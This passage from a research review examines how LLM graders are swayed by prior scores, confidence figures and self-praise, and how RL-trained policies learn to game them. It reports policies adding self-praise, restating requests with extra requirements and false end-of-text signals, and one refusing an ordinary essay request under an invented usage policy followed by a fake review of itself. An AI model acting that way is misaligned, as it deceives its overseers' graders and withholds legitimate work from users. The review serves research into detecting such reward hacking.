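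The warning worked better here. With it, accuracy on the second group was 74.43% with or without the wrong label, and GPT-4.1 switched only 7 of 163 correct judgments to that label. Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy to 68.04% even without a label, and adding the label lowered it further, to 62.56%. On the messages the classifier had got wrong, both prompts increased corrections, but the label cancelled much of the gain. The share corrected fell from 29.73% to 22.52% with the warning and from 36.94% to 22.52% with step-by-step reasoning.

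So the same warning to the same model protected its labels but did not reduce the average drop in its scores. Anyone who relies on a warning would have to test it on their own task.

### What else was in the prompt

Other studies suggest that the surroundings of a prior score, such as the revision notice, can move a grade by themselves.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested refinement-aware bias, which is a change in the grade when the grader knows that an answer is an improved version of an earlier one. Six graders scored refined answers to 500 questions, with and without the history of the refinement. With the history, ChatGPT's average score fell from 5.23 to 4.94 and GPT-4o's from 7.44 to 7.20. The other four graders' averages rose slightly, by at most 2.22% (Claude-3.5, from 7.51 to 7.68). Ye and colleagues write in their discussion that refined answers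 consistently got higher scores, but this doesn't match their figures, which suggest a small effect whose direction depends on the grader. The history included the original answer, so graders could compare the two versions, whereas Kapetanovic and colleagues' graders only learned that a revision had taken place.

Scores in a prompt often have a legitimate purpose. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes giving a grader one scored example, good or bad, to make its scoring more consistent. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) started from an unwanted effect of such an example. When they were grading a financial assistant, adding one example of a 4-point answer shifted the scores of unrelated answers.

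In the main experiment, adding a reference answer labeled "Score 5" changed between 35% and 49% of grades, depending on the grader and dataset. Some of these changes probably came from the reference answer itself, which gave the grader a whole model answer to compare with. Trivial edits are a more useful comparison. Writing the five possible scores as Roman numerals changed 16% of GPT-4o's grades on both of the datasets that had reference answers, and listing the rubric from 5 down to 1 changed 23%. Since edits with no content can change this many grades, a change after adding a number isn't necessarily due to the number.

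### Random numbers and trusted sources

Would a number have the same effect if the grader knew it was meaningless? Most of the evidence on this comes from estimation questions, where a model has to guess a quantity and the prompt mentions a figure first. Researchers usually summarise the result with an anchoring index:

anchoring index = (answer after a high number − answer after a low number) / (high number − low number)

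An index of 0 means the numbers had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers differed by as much as the numbers did.

Early results were mixed. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found no anchoring, using prompts that looked like lines of code, with a small or large number in one line and a quantity to estimate in the next. Lou and Sun found substantial anchoring in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave three GPT models 62 questions from a prediction game, each with a low or high hint, and measured an average anchoring index of about 0.45 for GPT-4, compared with 0.61 for people who had answered the same questions.

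The hints that changed answers most were other players' predictions, which Lou and Sun call expert opinions. One question gave the previous Sunday's temperature in Ottawa, 68°F, and asked for the temperature on a coming Sunday. A named player predicted either 60°F or 76°F. GPT-4o's average answers to the two versions were 15.3 degrees apart, so it had practically copied the hint. When the prompt told it to ignore the expert, the gap was 15.6 degrees. Step-by-step reasoning and asking the model to reflect on its answer didn't help either. Showing both predictions at once did help. GPT-4 then answered 68.5, compared with 68 when it saw neither. This worked in 8 of the 12 such questions, those where the model's answer without hints lay between the two predictions.

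It is debatable whether this is anchoring, because GPT-4o had no way to know next Sunday's weather and somebody's forecast is better than none. Its use of the forecast is harder to justify when it had been told to ignore it.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models with two kinds of number. In 60 questions, the number was a plausible answer. For example, the model first had to say whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. In the other 40, the number was plainly irrelevant. In one, the model was told that a slot machine had stopped on 114, then asked about the weight of a pelican. They counted a question as anchored if the shift in answers was both statistically significant and large.

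| Model | Anchored by a plausible number | Anchored by an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 5.0% |

The slot machine number mostly had little effect on the better models, but they still followed the plausible number about a third of the time. People are also less affected by random numbers. The figures for small models are harder to interpret because the measure for irrelevant numbers counts a large shift in either direction, so a model that was confused by the slot machine and guessed wildly would look anchored.

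A "9/10" at the end of an answer is relevant to a grader scoring out of 10, so the middle column is probably a better guide than the low rates in the last column. DeepSeek-R1 also shows that anchoring on these questions is only loosely connected to anchoring in grading. It was among the least anchored models on these questions, yet it still lowered its scores by 0.27 in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment.

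Newer models still show the effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes estimation questions tied to a bet on which side of a threshold the answer falls. With reasoning effort set to high, Claude Opus 4.8 gave much higher answers when the threshold was high than when it was low.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) has the cleanest design for separating the two explanations. Jhang tested late-2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 50 factual questions. Each question comes with a number that is either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt attributes the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and another attributes the same number to a reliable reference source. Jhang computes an anchoring index for each version, on a logarithmic scale, and subtracts the random-number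 index from the reference-source index to measure how much the source matters.

The same comparison could be made with graders. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) did something similar with words in *Faithful or Fabricated?*. Their graders compared two summaries of the same text, one by a language model and one by an older extraction program. The summaries carried no labels, true labels, swapped labels or an official-looking but uninformative badge. Both the swapped labels and the badges affected the graders' decisions and explanations. Comparing a badge with a label is roughly like comparing a random number with a real score. Kapetanovic and colleagues say their own experiment lacked a matched prompt with an irrelevant number.

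### High numbers

The closest test of high numbers used photographs. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) printed "Rate this image as X/10" on each of 700 street scenes from 14 cities, with X set to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Six small AI models then rated each photo's visual appeal from 0 to 10. All six models' ratings moved towards the printed number. On average, the printed text affected ratings 2.5 times as much as severely degrading the image did.

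Qwen3-VL-8B was the extreme case. When the photos showed a 2, 4, 6 or 8, it returned exactly that number for all 700 images. An 8 raised its average rating by 3.37 points and a 0 lowered it by 3.99. MiniCPM-V-4's average moved less, rising 1.04 with an 8 and falling 1.93 with a 0. The downward shifts were larger for both models, partly because 0 was further than 8 from the ratings they gave unmarked photos. Since copying an 8 raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average by 3.37, its average for unmarked photos must have been about 4.6.

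The text on the photos was a command, so a model that copied it might just have been following instructions. To check this, Shalankin tried three other wordings on three of the models. "Score: X/10" had a stronger effect than the command or the other two wordings, and when X was 8, Qwen3-VL-4B copied the number outright. "Another person rated this X/10" was generally the weakest. A bare "X/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B, the most resistant model, but it did affect the other two.

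This is better evidence about planted numbers than anything in Kapetanovic and colleagues' study, because the number was inside the thing being graded and high values pushed ratings up. "Score: 8/10" also looks almost exactly like a self-assigned score, and it worked without a command. Asking the models to analyse the image step by step first did not eliminate the effect. But the models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and judging the appeal of a street scene is very subjective. A grader with a rubric and a text it can check has more information on which to base a score.

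Low numbers may still influence graders more than high ones. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) had graders make a series of yes-or-no judgments in one conversation and tested whether earlier verdicts affected the next. Across 12 models and 84,088 calls, the earlier verdicts shifted the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points, and mostly negative histories had about 1.5 times the effect of mostly positive ones. Those verdicts were about other items, so the test is only loosely comparable to showing a grader a score for the same answer. If scores have a similar effect, Kapetanovic and colleagues' figures overstate how much a high number of the same kind would influence a grader.

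In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced which internal connections carry the influence of an irrelevant number in Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The connections they found using low numbers also accounted well for the effect of high numbers in the same model. This makes it less likely that anchoring only works downwards, though the task was multiple choice, not grading.

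Some graders could also give an answer a lower score when shown a high one. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had graders rate an answer alongside other models' answers, without any scores. Mistral-7B rated the same answer higher when the other answers were all correct and lower when they were all wrong, while other graders did the opposite. A high number might likewise make an ordinary answer look worse by comparison. A model training against such a grader would reduce its reward by writing "9/10".

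None of these tests attributes the number to the answer's author, so they can't show whether graders discount a self-assigned score. Jhang's design could easily be extended to test this by attributing the same "9/10" to a random generator, an earlier grader or the model that wrote the answer.

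## Tests that attach a confidence figure to an answer

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a confidence score to the end of each answer, where a model in training would put it. They used answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models that has a better and a worse answer for each of about 3,000 prompts. The added line, such as "Confidence: 8", contained a random whole number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. They also placed an instruction before each prompt asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, so the added line looked like the answering model's reply to that request.

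### One answer, two figures

The first of four comparisons used the answers without confidence figures, as a baseline. The second gave the worse answer a high figure and the better answer a low one. The third compared two copies of the better answer, one with a high figure and one with a low one, and the fourth did the same with the worse answer.

In the third and fourth comparisons, the two copies differ only in the value of the confidence figure. They have the same length, tone and correctness, and both end in a confidence line.

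The table gives the counts for five of the graders, all of which return a number and write no verdict.

| Grader | Better answer: prefers high / low figure | Worse answer: prefers high / low figure | Worse answer wins, no figures | Worse answer wins, figures reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 2,884 / 89 | 2,598 / 374 | 231 | 1,754 |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 2,908 / 76 | 2,785 / 177 | 514 | 1,542 |
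| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2,716 / 267 | 2,437 / 545 | 198 | 1,540 |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | 2,829 / 154 | 2,467 / 516 | 248 | 1,151 |
| UltraRM-13B | 1,610 / 1,289 | 1,615 / 1,301 | 965 | 1,028 |

Leng and colleagues tested 15 graders this way, and all 15 preferred the high figure more often than the low one. Even on the worse answers, they did so between 55% (UltraRM-13B) and 94% of the time. For ten of the 15, reversing the figures made the worse answer win most of the time. ArmoRM favoured high figures a little more often on the better answers (97%) than on the worse ones (87%), so whether the confidence was deserved had some effect on its choices, but not nearly enough to reverse its preference.

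Much of this effect depends on the prompt asking for a confidence rating. When Leng and colleagues removed that instruction but kept the figures, ArmoRM split almost evenly on the worse answers, 1,510 to 1,358. The worse answer then won 322 times when the figures were reversed, compared with 231 times without figures. Across the 15 graders, the median rate of preferring the high figure on worse answers fell from 83% to 63%. Thirteen still leaned towards high figures, but StableLM-2-12B-chat clearly preferred low ones. An unrequested "95% sure" would therefore help with most of these graders, but much less than one the prompt had asked for.

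The counts also don't show how much higher the winning copy's reward was, so a lead of a thousandth of a point counts the same as a large one. The comparison with reversed figures partly makes up for this, since a trivial lead could not overturn so many choices. The tests also never compare an answer that has a figure with the same answer without one, so they can't show whether a 9 raises the reward, or a 2 lowers it and a 9 does nothing. This hardly matters if the prompt demands a figure, but when the figure is optional, a policy gains nothing by adding one if the grader only penalizes low figures.

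### What happened to the policies

Leng and colleagues first compared two existing models before and after training on human preferences. One was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method that doesn't compare answers within a group as GRPO does. The other was trained with a method that learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The models' confidence ratings were fairly spread out before this training and bunched near the top of the scale afterwards.

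That comparison can't show what caused the change, so the researchers' own training runs are more useful. They trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on 20,480 prompts, starting from versions with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. One arm used ordinary PPO and didn't ask for confidence. Another used the same reward model but asked for a confidence figure in 25% of the single-turn prompts. This second arm comes closest to testing the whole question, because its policy had to state a figure and its grader was biased towards high ones. For Llama, that grader was the second in the table above, which chose the high figure on 94% of the worse answers.

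The main measure is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A model that gives 10/10 confidence every time and is right 70% of the time has an error of 0.30.

This measure falls whenever a model gets better at the task, even if its stated confidence stays the same. If the model above starts getting 80% of answers right but still always gives 10/10 confidence, its error drops to 0.20. Adding accuracy back to the error corrects for this. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the calibration error, so average confidence can't exceed the sum of accuracy and error. That sum equals average confidence when the model is overconfident in every bin, as these models mostly seem to be. The table averages both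 quantities over six question sets, from school maths to professional exams.

| Policy | Error: before / PPO / PPO with requests | Confidence ceiling: before / PPO / PPO with requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, direct answers | 0.43 / 0.41 / 0.46 | 94.1% / 95.2% / 99.7% |
| Llama3-8B, step by step | 0.35 / 0.30 / 0.35 | 93.0% / 94.2% / 98.7% |
| Mistral-7B, direct answers | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.41 | 94.7% / 95.8% / 96.6% |
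| Mistral-7B, step by step | 0.34 / 0.34 / 0.33 | 96.1% / 97.0% / 97.1% |

Llama trained with requests ended up saying 10/10 almost every time. When it answered the school maths problems directly, it was right 10.5% of the time, and its calibration error was 0.895, which is the gap between that accuracy and full confidence. It was already badly overconfident on those problems before training, with a ceiling of 98%. The change was larger on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the ceiling rose from 87% to 99%.

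The grader's bias probably caused most of this rise. Another possible cause is the requests themselves, since practice at stating confidence could entrench whatever figure a model already favours. But Leng and colleagues also used the same prompts with their intended remedy, a grader retrained to favour high figures only on better answers, and Llama's ceiling for direct answers was then 92%.

Mistral barely changed. Leng and colleagues trained it with a different grader and more gently, using a fifth of Llama's learning rate and a penalty five times as strong for drifting from the starting model. Either difference could explain the weak result, but only one trained model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama, showed a clear effect.

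Still, that one run had what most studies of planted numbers lack: an existing grader with a measured bias, a policy that nobody had first fine-tuned on inflated figures, and figures that rose during training. It can't show whether a grader that writes out its reasoning would have the same effect, or whether a policy would start to give figures without being asked.

### Overconfidence without a reward for it

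The results for ordinary PPO need another explanation, because its policy saw no requests for confidence during training and the grader had few if any figures to reward. Leng and colleagues describe its calibration as worse than before training, but in their Llama results the calibration error was lower in 9 of 12 comparisons. The confidence ceiling rose in all 12, but only by about one percentage point on average. Accuracy rose more, so the error fell.

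A small rise could come from a preference for assertive prose. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters favour fluent, complete answers over admissions of doubt, and that reward models trained on their choices pass this preference on to the models they train. A model that learns to sound sure may also give higher confidence figures when asked for them. The essay contains no measurements, but tests of reward models support part of its argument.

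Models can also become overconfident without a biased grader. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* finds extreme overconfidence in models rewarded only for answers that a program could verify. It traces this overconfidence to the reasoning written before the decision, which makes one option look nearly certain before the model gives its answer. This is a parallel at best, because the study measured the probabilities the model assigned to its decision, not the confidence figures it stated.

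*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence figures to a small set of internal components that are insensitive to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting only the ten most important components greatly improved calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models mostly state the same few confidence values when training begins, which limits exploration during reinforcement learning.

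High confidence figures are therefore far more common before training than the tricks that Lyu and colleagues studied. When a prompt asks for a figure, training with a biased grader only has to remove the remaining low figures, and training with a fair grader has few low figures to reinforce.

### Newer reward models

Have reward models improved since 2024? Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, four of them at or near the state of the art. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", using both right and wrong values of X. A grader that can do the task should rank the four versions in this order:

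right and direct ≥ right but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five graders reversed the last two places in this order, preferring direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When right answers were hedged, the graders' accuracy in picking them over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%.

In a second test, Fein and colleagues adapted Leng's prompt and ended each answer with "confidence: low", "medium" or "high". They correlated the ending a grader preferred with whether it had picked the right answer to that question. A grader that preferred "high" only on questions it got right would score near 1. The five graders scored between 0.00 and 0.35. The highest score came from a newer Skywork model that led the public leaderboard at the time.

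This test closely replicates the idea, but Fein and colleagues used words instead of numbers because some graders had quirks about particular points on a numerical scale. Graders therefore may not respond smoothly to planted numbers, since one might favor an 8 over a 9 for no good reason. The correlations also don't show how often each grader preferred "high", so they aren't comparable with the 2024 counts.

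### Certainty and doubt in words

Graders that write verdicts respond differently. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five of them on answers that expressed certainty ("very confidently"), doubt ("I'm not sure") or neither. In one task, the grader used a reference answer to judge whether a single answer was correct. In the other, it had to pick the correct answer from a pair without a reference.

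| Grader | Correct GPT-4 answers accepted: plain / certain / doubtful | Picks the correct answer of two: both plain | Picks the correct answer of two: correct one doubtful, wrong one certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% / 90.1% / 47.8% | 77.0% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% / 94.4% / 91.8% | 88.5% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% / 77.9% / 77.4% | 77.3% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% / 86.5% / 88.5% | 92.9% | 88.8% |
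| GPT-4o | 92.7% / 91.2% / 73.7% | 93.3% | 90.3% |

Expressing doubt in an answer usually lowered its grade, sometimes by a lot, even when the grader had the reference answer. Most graders also slightly preferred a plain answer to one that expressed confidence. Llama-3-8B accepted 53% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were stated plainly, but only 38% when they sounded certain. A policy trained against these graders would learn to drop its hedges, but it wouldn't be rewarded for adding "I am very confident".

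The last column is the nearest equivalent to Leng's reversed figures. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3 points, while ArmoRM went from preferring the better answer 92% of the time to 41%. The two tests differ in too many ways to say why one drop was so much larger. Leng's test used numbers and the other used words, only Leng's prompt asked for confidence, and the answers came from different collections. Some of GPT-4o's drop may also be due to awkward phrasing. One test answer reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which a grader could mark down for style.

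The penalty for doubt was big enough to change a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the grader, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added doubt to GPT-4o's answers. Human judgments varied much less. Nine annotators with reference answers were right 87.3% of the time on both plain answers and answers that expressed certainty, and 87.0% of the time on those that expressed doubt. This doesn't refute *The Polite Liar*, because raters who choose between two chatbot answers usually have no reference answer to check.

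The researchers left numbers out on the grounds that people find numeric confidence hard to interpret. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) finds that graders resist several known biases, including a preference for longer answers, better when they reason first, but it didn't test confidence figures. Nobody seems to have repeated Leng's comparison of identical answers on a grader that reasons in writing. Reasoning may not help there, since Kapetanovic and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1 more sensitive to the value of a prior score.

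### When a grader should use the figure

Graders may be right to give confidence figures some weight. As with Kapetanovic and colleagues' made-up prior scores, Leng's graders had no indication that the figures were random, so it may have been reasonable to treat a high one as evidence of quality. The "worse" answers in RewardBench also aren't always wrong. One gives a decent explanation of how to clean a car thoroughly, so "Confidence: 2" looks out of place under it, and a good grader might well prefer an 8. This reasoning doesn't justify the graders' preference in Fein and colleagues' study for unhedged answers even when those answers were factually wrong.

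How much a confidence figure should affect a grader's estimate depends on how often the model attaches that figure to right and wrong answers. Suppose a grader estimates that an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model attaches 10/10 to 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. A 10/10 is then twice as likely on a right answer as on a wrong one, so it should double the odds from 1.5 to 3, which raises the probability to 75%. If the model attaches 10/10 to every answer, the figure should not change the grader's estimate.

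Current models are often close to the second case. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to estimate an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the guess was right or tended to be higher when the guess was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so the figure mostly identified which model had answered. That is only one unusual task, but *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) also found numbers to be the least reliable form of self-report. In situations that called for uncertainty, its model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time in words, 27% when the test was whether it would abstain, and 80% when it gave a number.

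A grader may be better than an answer's author at judging how likely the answer is to be correct. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as a user's. The gap reached 19.5% on school maths problems, and the models' confidence was less well calibrated for the answers presented as their own. A grader loses any such advantage if it defers to the author's confidence figure.

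Training can make confidence figures more reliable. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that rewarded justified confidence and penalised overconfident errors. Before it, the model was confident when wrong; afterwards, it was uncertain when wrong. A grader that ignored this model's figures would lose information. Even so, when the researchers used an LLM to classify the model's mistakes, they told that LLM to disregard the stated confidence.

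To decide between the two readings for a particular policy, a developer would need to measure two things on questions with known answers. The first is how often the policy attaches each figure to right and to wrong answers, which determines how much the figure should affect the grade. The second is how far the grade moves when the developer changes only the figure. If the grade moves further than the first measurement justifies, the grader is biased. A simpler check is whether the grader's verdicts are more accurate with the real figures than without them.

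For GRPO, the first measurement has to compare answers to the same question. *B-score* (2025) found that GPT-4o's stated confidence was nearly the same across different answers to one question and seemed to reflect only the question's difficulty. Such figures can look well calibrated over a whole test set, because they are high on easy questions and low on hard ones, and still be useless for ranking the answers in a group.

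The developer would also have to repeat the measurements during training, because rewarding high confidence figures can make them uninformative. On a set of science questions that Llama answered directly, Leng and colleagues measured how often a right answer got a higher figure than a wrong one, counting ties as half. The rate was 61% before training and 65% after ordinary PPO. After PPO with requests for confidence, it was 50%, the same as chance.

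## What models trained against graders have learned to write

Leng and colleagues' Llama policy learned to state higher confidence, but its prompts included a request for confidence figures. Other policies have learned to add unprompted praise for their own answers, claims that the answers meet every requirement and, in one case, a length that the answer can't have had. No published training study appears to show a policy learning to give itself a score such as "9/10".

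### A bonus for self-praise

The clearest view of self-praise spreading comes from the runs in which Wang and colleagues built a bonus into the reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Two copies of a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, did the grading, one giving an ordinary grade from 0 to 1 and the other checking for the chosen feature. The policy received

reward = ordinary grade + 0.5 if the answer has the feature

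Half a point is a lot on this scale. A mediocre answer graded 0.5 that praised itself earned as much as a perfect answer that didn't.

Wang and colleagues tried four features: particular words, a rigid format, polite closing phrases and explicit self-praise. They paired each with two task sets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical conversations). The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, including both self-praise runs.

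To find when the hacking began, they tracked the average gap between the full reward and the ordinary grade, and the share of top-scoring answers that had the feature. The onset was the first step at which both passed their thresholds. Any single choice of thresholds would be arbitrary, so they tried 12 pairs and used the most common result. At the middle threshold for the gap, 0.10, about a fifth of all answers received the bonus. Self-praise therefore began before the measured onset and was well established by then.

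| Feature that earned the bonus | Tasks | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite closing phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Rigid format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |

Self-praise came last on both collections. The 300-step runs in which Lyu and colleagues tested exposure would have ended long before either onset.

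### Why self-praise came late

The last column of the table contains Wang and colleagues' explanation. They looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and counted an answer as successful if its ordinary grade was above 0.5. The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers / odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers

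If 10% of unsuccessful answers contained self-praise (odds of 1 to 9), an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean that about 5.6% of successful answers did too.

GRPO assigns credit to whole answers, so a feature found mostly in good answers can become more common even before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise appeared mostly in weak answers, whose low grades offset part of the bonus.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on six runs, and the features also differed in how common they were to begin with. Qwen3-4B wrote self-praise 95% of the time when simply asked to, so inability was not the problem with that feature.

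How quickly a policy learns to plant a number likewise depends on which answers the number tends to appear in. A policy that adds "9/10" mainly to weak answers, perhaps to make up for their flaws, would learn to do so slowly. Nobody seems to have measured which answers planted numbers appear in.

The onset also came sooner with a larger bonus. In the run that rewarded particular words on HealthBench, Wang and colleagues saw it at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0. An existing grader would probably raise its grade for a "9/10" by much less than 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, so a policy would presumably take longer to learn to write it.

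### What the habit cost

Both self-praising policies ended up worse at their tasks than the model was before training.

| Test | Before training | Trained without a bonus | Trained with the self-praise bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (policy trained on VerInstruct) | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench (policy trained on HealthBench) | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |

The other bonuses lowered scores less. The policies that learned to use particular words scored 27.3 on IFBench and 44.4 on HealthBench. Part of the drop on IFBench could come from the self-praise itself, because the benchmark checks whether answers follow strict instructions, and a closing remark about the answer's quality can violate them.

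On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the same tricks work on the benchmark's grader. But the self-praising policy from HealthBench scored lower than its counterpart (8.5 against 10.6), so the evidence for this is weak.

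The bonus was artificial, so these runs don't show that ordinary graders reward self-praise. If anything, the ordinary grades are weak evidence of the opposite, since they levelled off or fell as self-praise spread, and early answers with self-praise tended to get low grades. Perhaps those answers were weaker and would have scored even lower without the praise. Wang and colleagues don't report how much of the self-praise contained a figure. Either a closing "9/10" or a sentence of praise without a number would probably have earned the bonus.

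### Finding the onset in a training log

In practice, developers see only the total reward, which rises whether the policy is improving or cheating. Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent that reads the training log and estimates when hacking began. The agent has access to the step number, prompt, answer, total score and rubric, but not to each grader's share of the score or the feature that earns the bonus.

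The agent can open any step, compute statistics, run its own Python code and keep notes on its hypotheses. It usually starts by comparing early answers with late ones to find a suspicious pattern. It then measures how common that pattern is at widely spaced steps and searches more closely around the point where the pattern starts to become more common. In one self-praise log, the policy phrased its praise in many ways, so word statistics weren't enough. The agent read high-scoring answers from different stages of training and chose step 480 as the onset, two steps after the reference onset.

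Wang and colleagues compared the agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, and with a simpler monitor that read three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The last column gives the sum of the errors over all six logs.

| Detector | VerInstruct self-praise | HealthBench self-praise | Total error in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference onset | 478 | 460 | |
| Log-reading agent (Qwen3.5-plus) | 482 | 454 | 120 |
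| Log-reading agent (Qwen3.5-397B) | 489 | 459 | 167 |
| Claude Code (Opus) | 470 | 450 | 274 |
| Claude Code (Haiku) | 490 | 158 | 420 |
| Fixed monitor | 332 | no alert | missed three logs |

The specialised agent did best overall, but its advantage on self-praise was small. Claude Code with Opus was within 10 steps both times on self-praise, and most of its error came from the log with the format bonus, where it was 180 steps early. The fixed monitor did badly because it judged each step separately, and a self-praising answer may not look suspicious until it's compared with the policy's earlier answers. Showing the monitor the scores didn't help.

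The agent can identify when hacking began but misidentify the hack. The version that used Qwen3.5-397B was one step off on the onset of self-praise in HealthBench, but it described the pattern as a formatting template. In another log, it labeled a stock closing phrase as self-praise. A developer who changed the grader based on these labels would fix the wrong thing. All six logs contained hacking, so the test can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a run without hacking.

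The agent costs only about five cents per log with Qwen3.5-plus. But a developer worried just about self-assigned scores doesn't need it, since a text search for strings such as "/10" at each step would find most of them. The agent is more useful for finding patterns nobody thought to search for.

### Self-praise without a bonus

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the reference grader and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They didn't build any flaw into the graders. The smaller graders then supplied the reward for training policies with GRPO. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader gave to each, so a grader that gave 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each would produce a reward of 7.5. Finally,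 gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 prompts that weren't in their training data.

Some of the small graders gave a score immediately, and the policies trained against them hacked the reward in the usual way. Most of these policies reached the top score of 9 from their training grader while gpt-oss-120b's scores for them collapsed. Larger graders, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the collapse, and penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point didn't prevent it.

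Other graders were first trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and they reasoned before scoring. These graders seemed to solve the problem. The policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too, slowly at first and then much faster after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps.

A Llama-3.1-8B policy, trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader, learned to refuse requests. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it declined and cited a usage policy it had invented that forbade this exact request. It then added a favourable review of its refusal, presented as though the answer had already ended. All 100 outputs that the researchers checked followed this strategy.

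The reference grader gave the refusal a 9, even though its instructions were to look for answers crafted to win a high score and treat them as very poor. In its reasoning, it wrote, "There's no adversarial content." Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target the trick, but the trick still worked on gpt-oss-120b.

The policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. On creative writing, it scored 89.6% against answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Of the 28 other models listed, only OpenAI's o3 did better, with 92.4%. On hard prompts, which are mostly technical questions, the policy scored 39.1% against o3-mini. Policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B scored lower.

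Liu and colleagues then repeated the training with an 8-billion-parameter grader that compared pairs of answers. Each answer's reward was the share of other answers in its group that it beat. With Arena-Hard's correction for style, the policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with o3's 86.8%. Without the correction, it won more than 97% of the time on both.

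Its strategy had also changed. The published example attempts the task, but it also restates the user's request with extra formatting requirements that its own answer meets. It repeats that the output is correct and complete, and contains many false signals that the text has ended. GPT-4.1 mistook the extra requirements for the user's and marked down o3-mini's answer for ignoring them. Arena-Hard's instructions tell the grader to write its own answer before judging, but the answer GPT-4.1 wrote was essentially a copy of the policy's.

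The 4-billion-parameter grader learned by copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and probably copied some of its weaknesses too, which may help explain why tricks that worked on the small grader also fooled much larger ones. Another version of the small grader learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Its scores agreed with gpt-oss-120b's almost as well (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but policies trained against it didn't fool gpt-oss-120b. Checking a policy with the model that taught its grader is therefore not an independent check, and agreement between the two on ordinary answers doesn't reveal the problem.

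### Did the numbers help?

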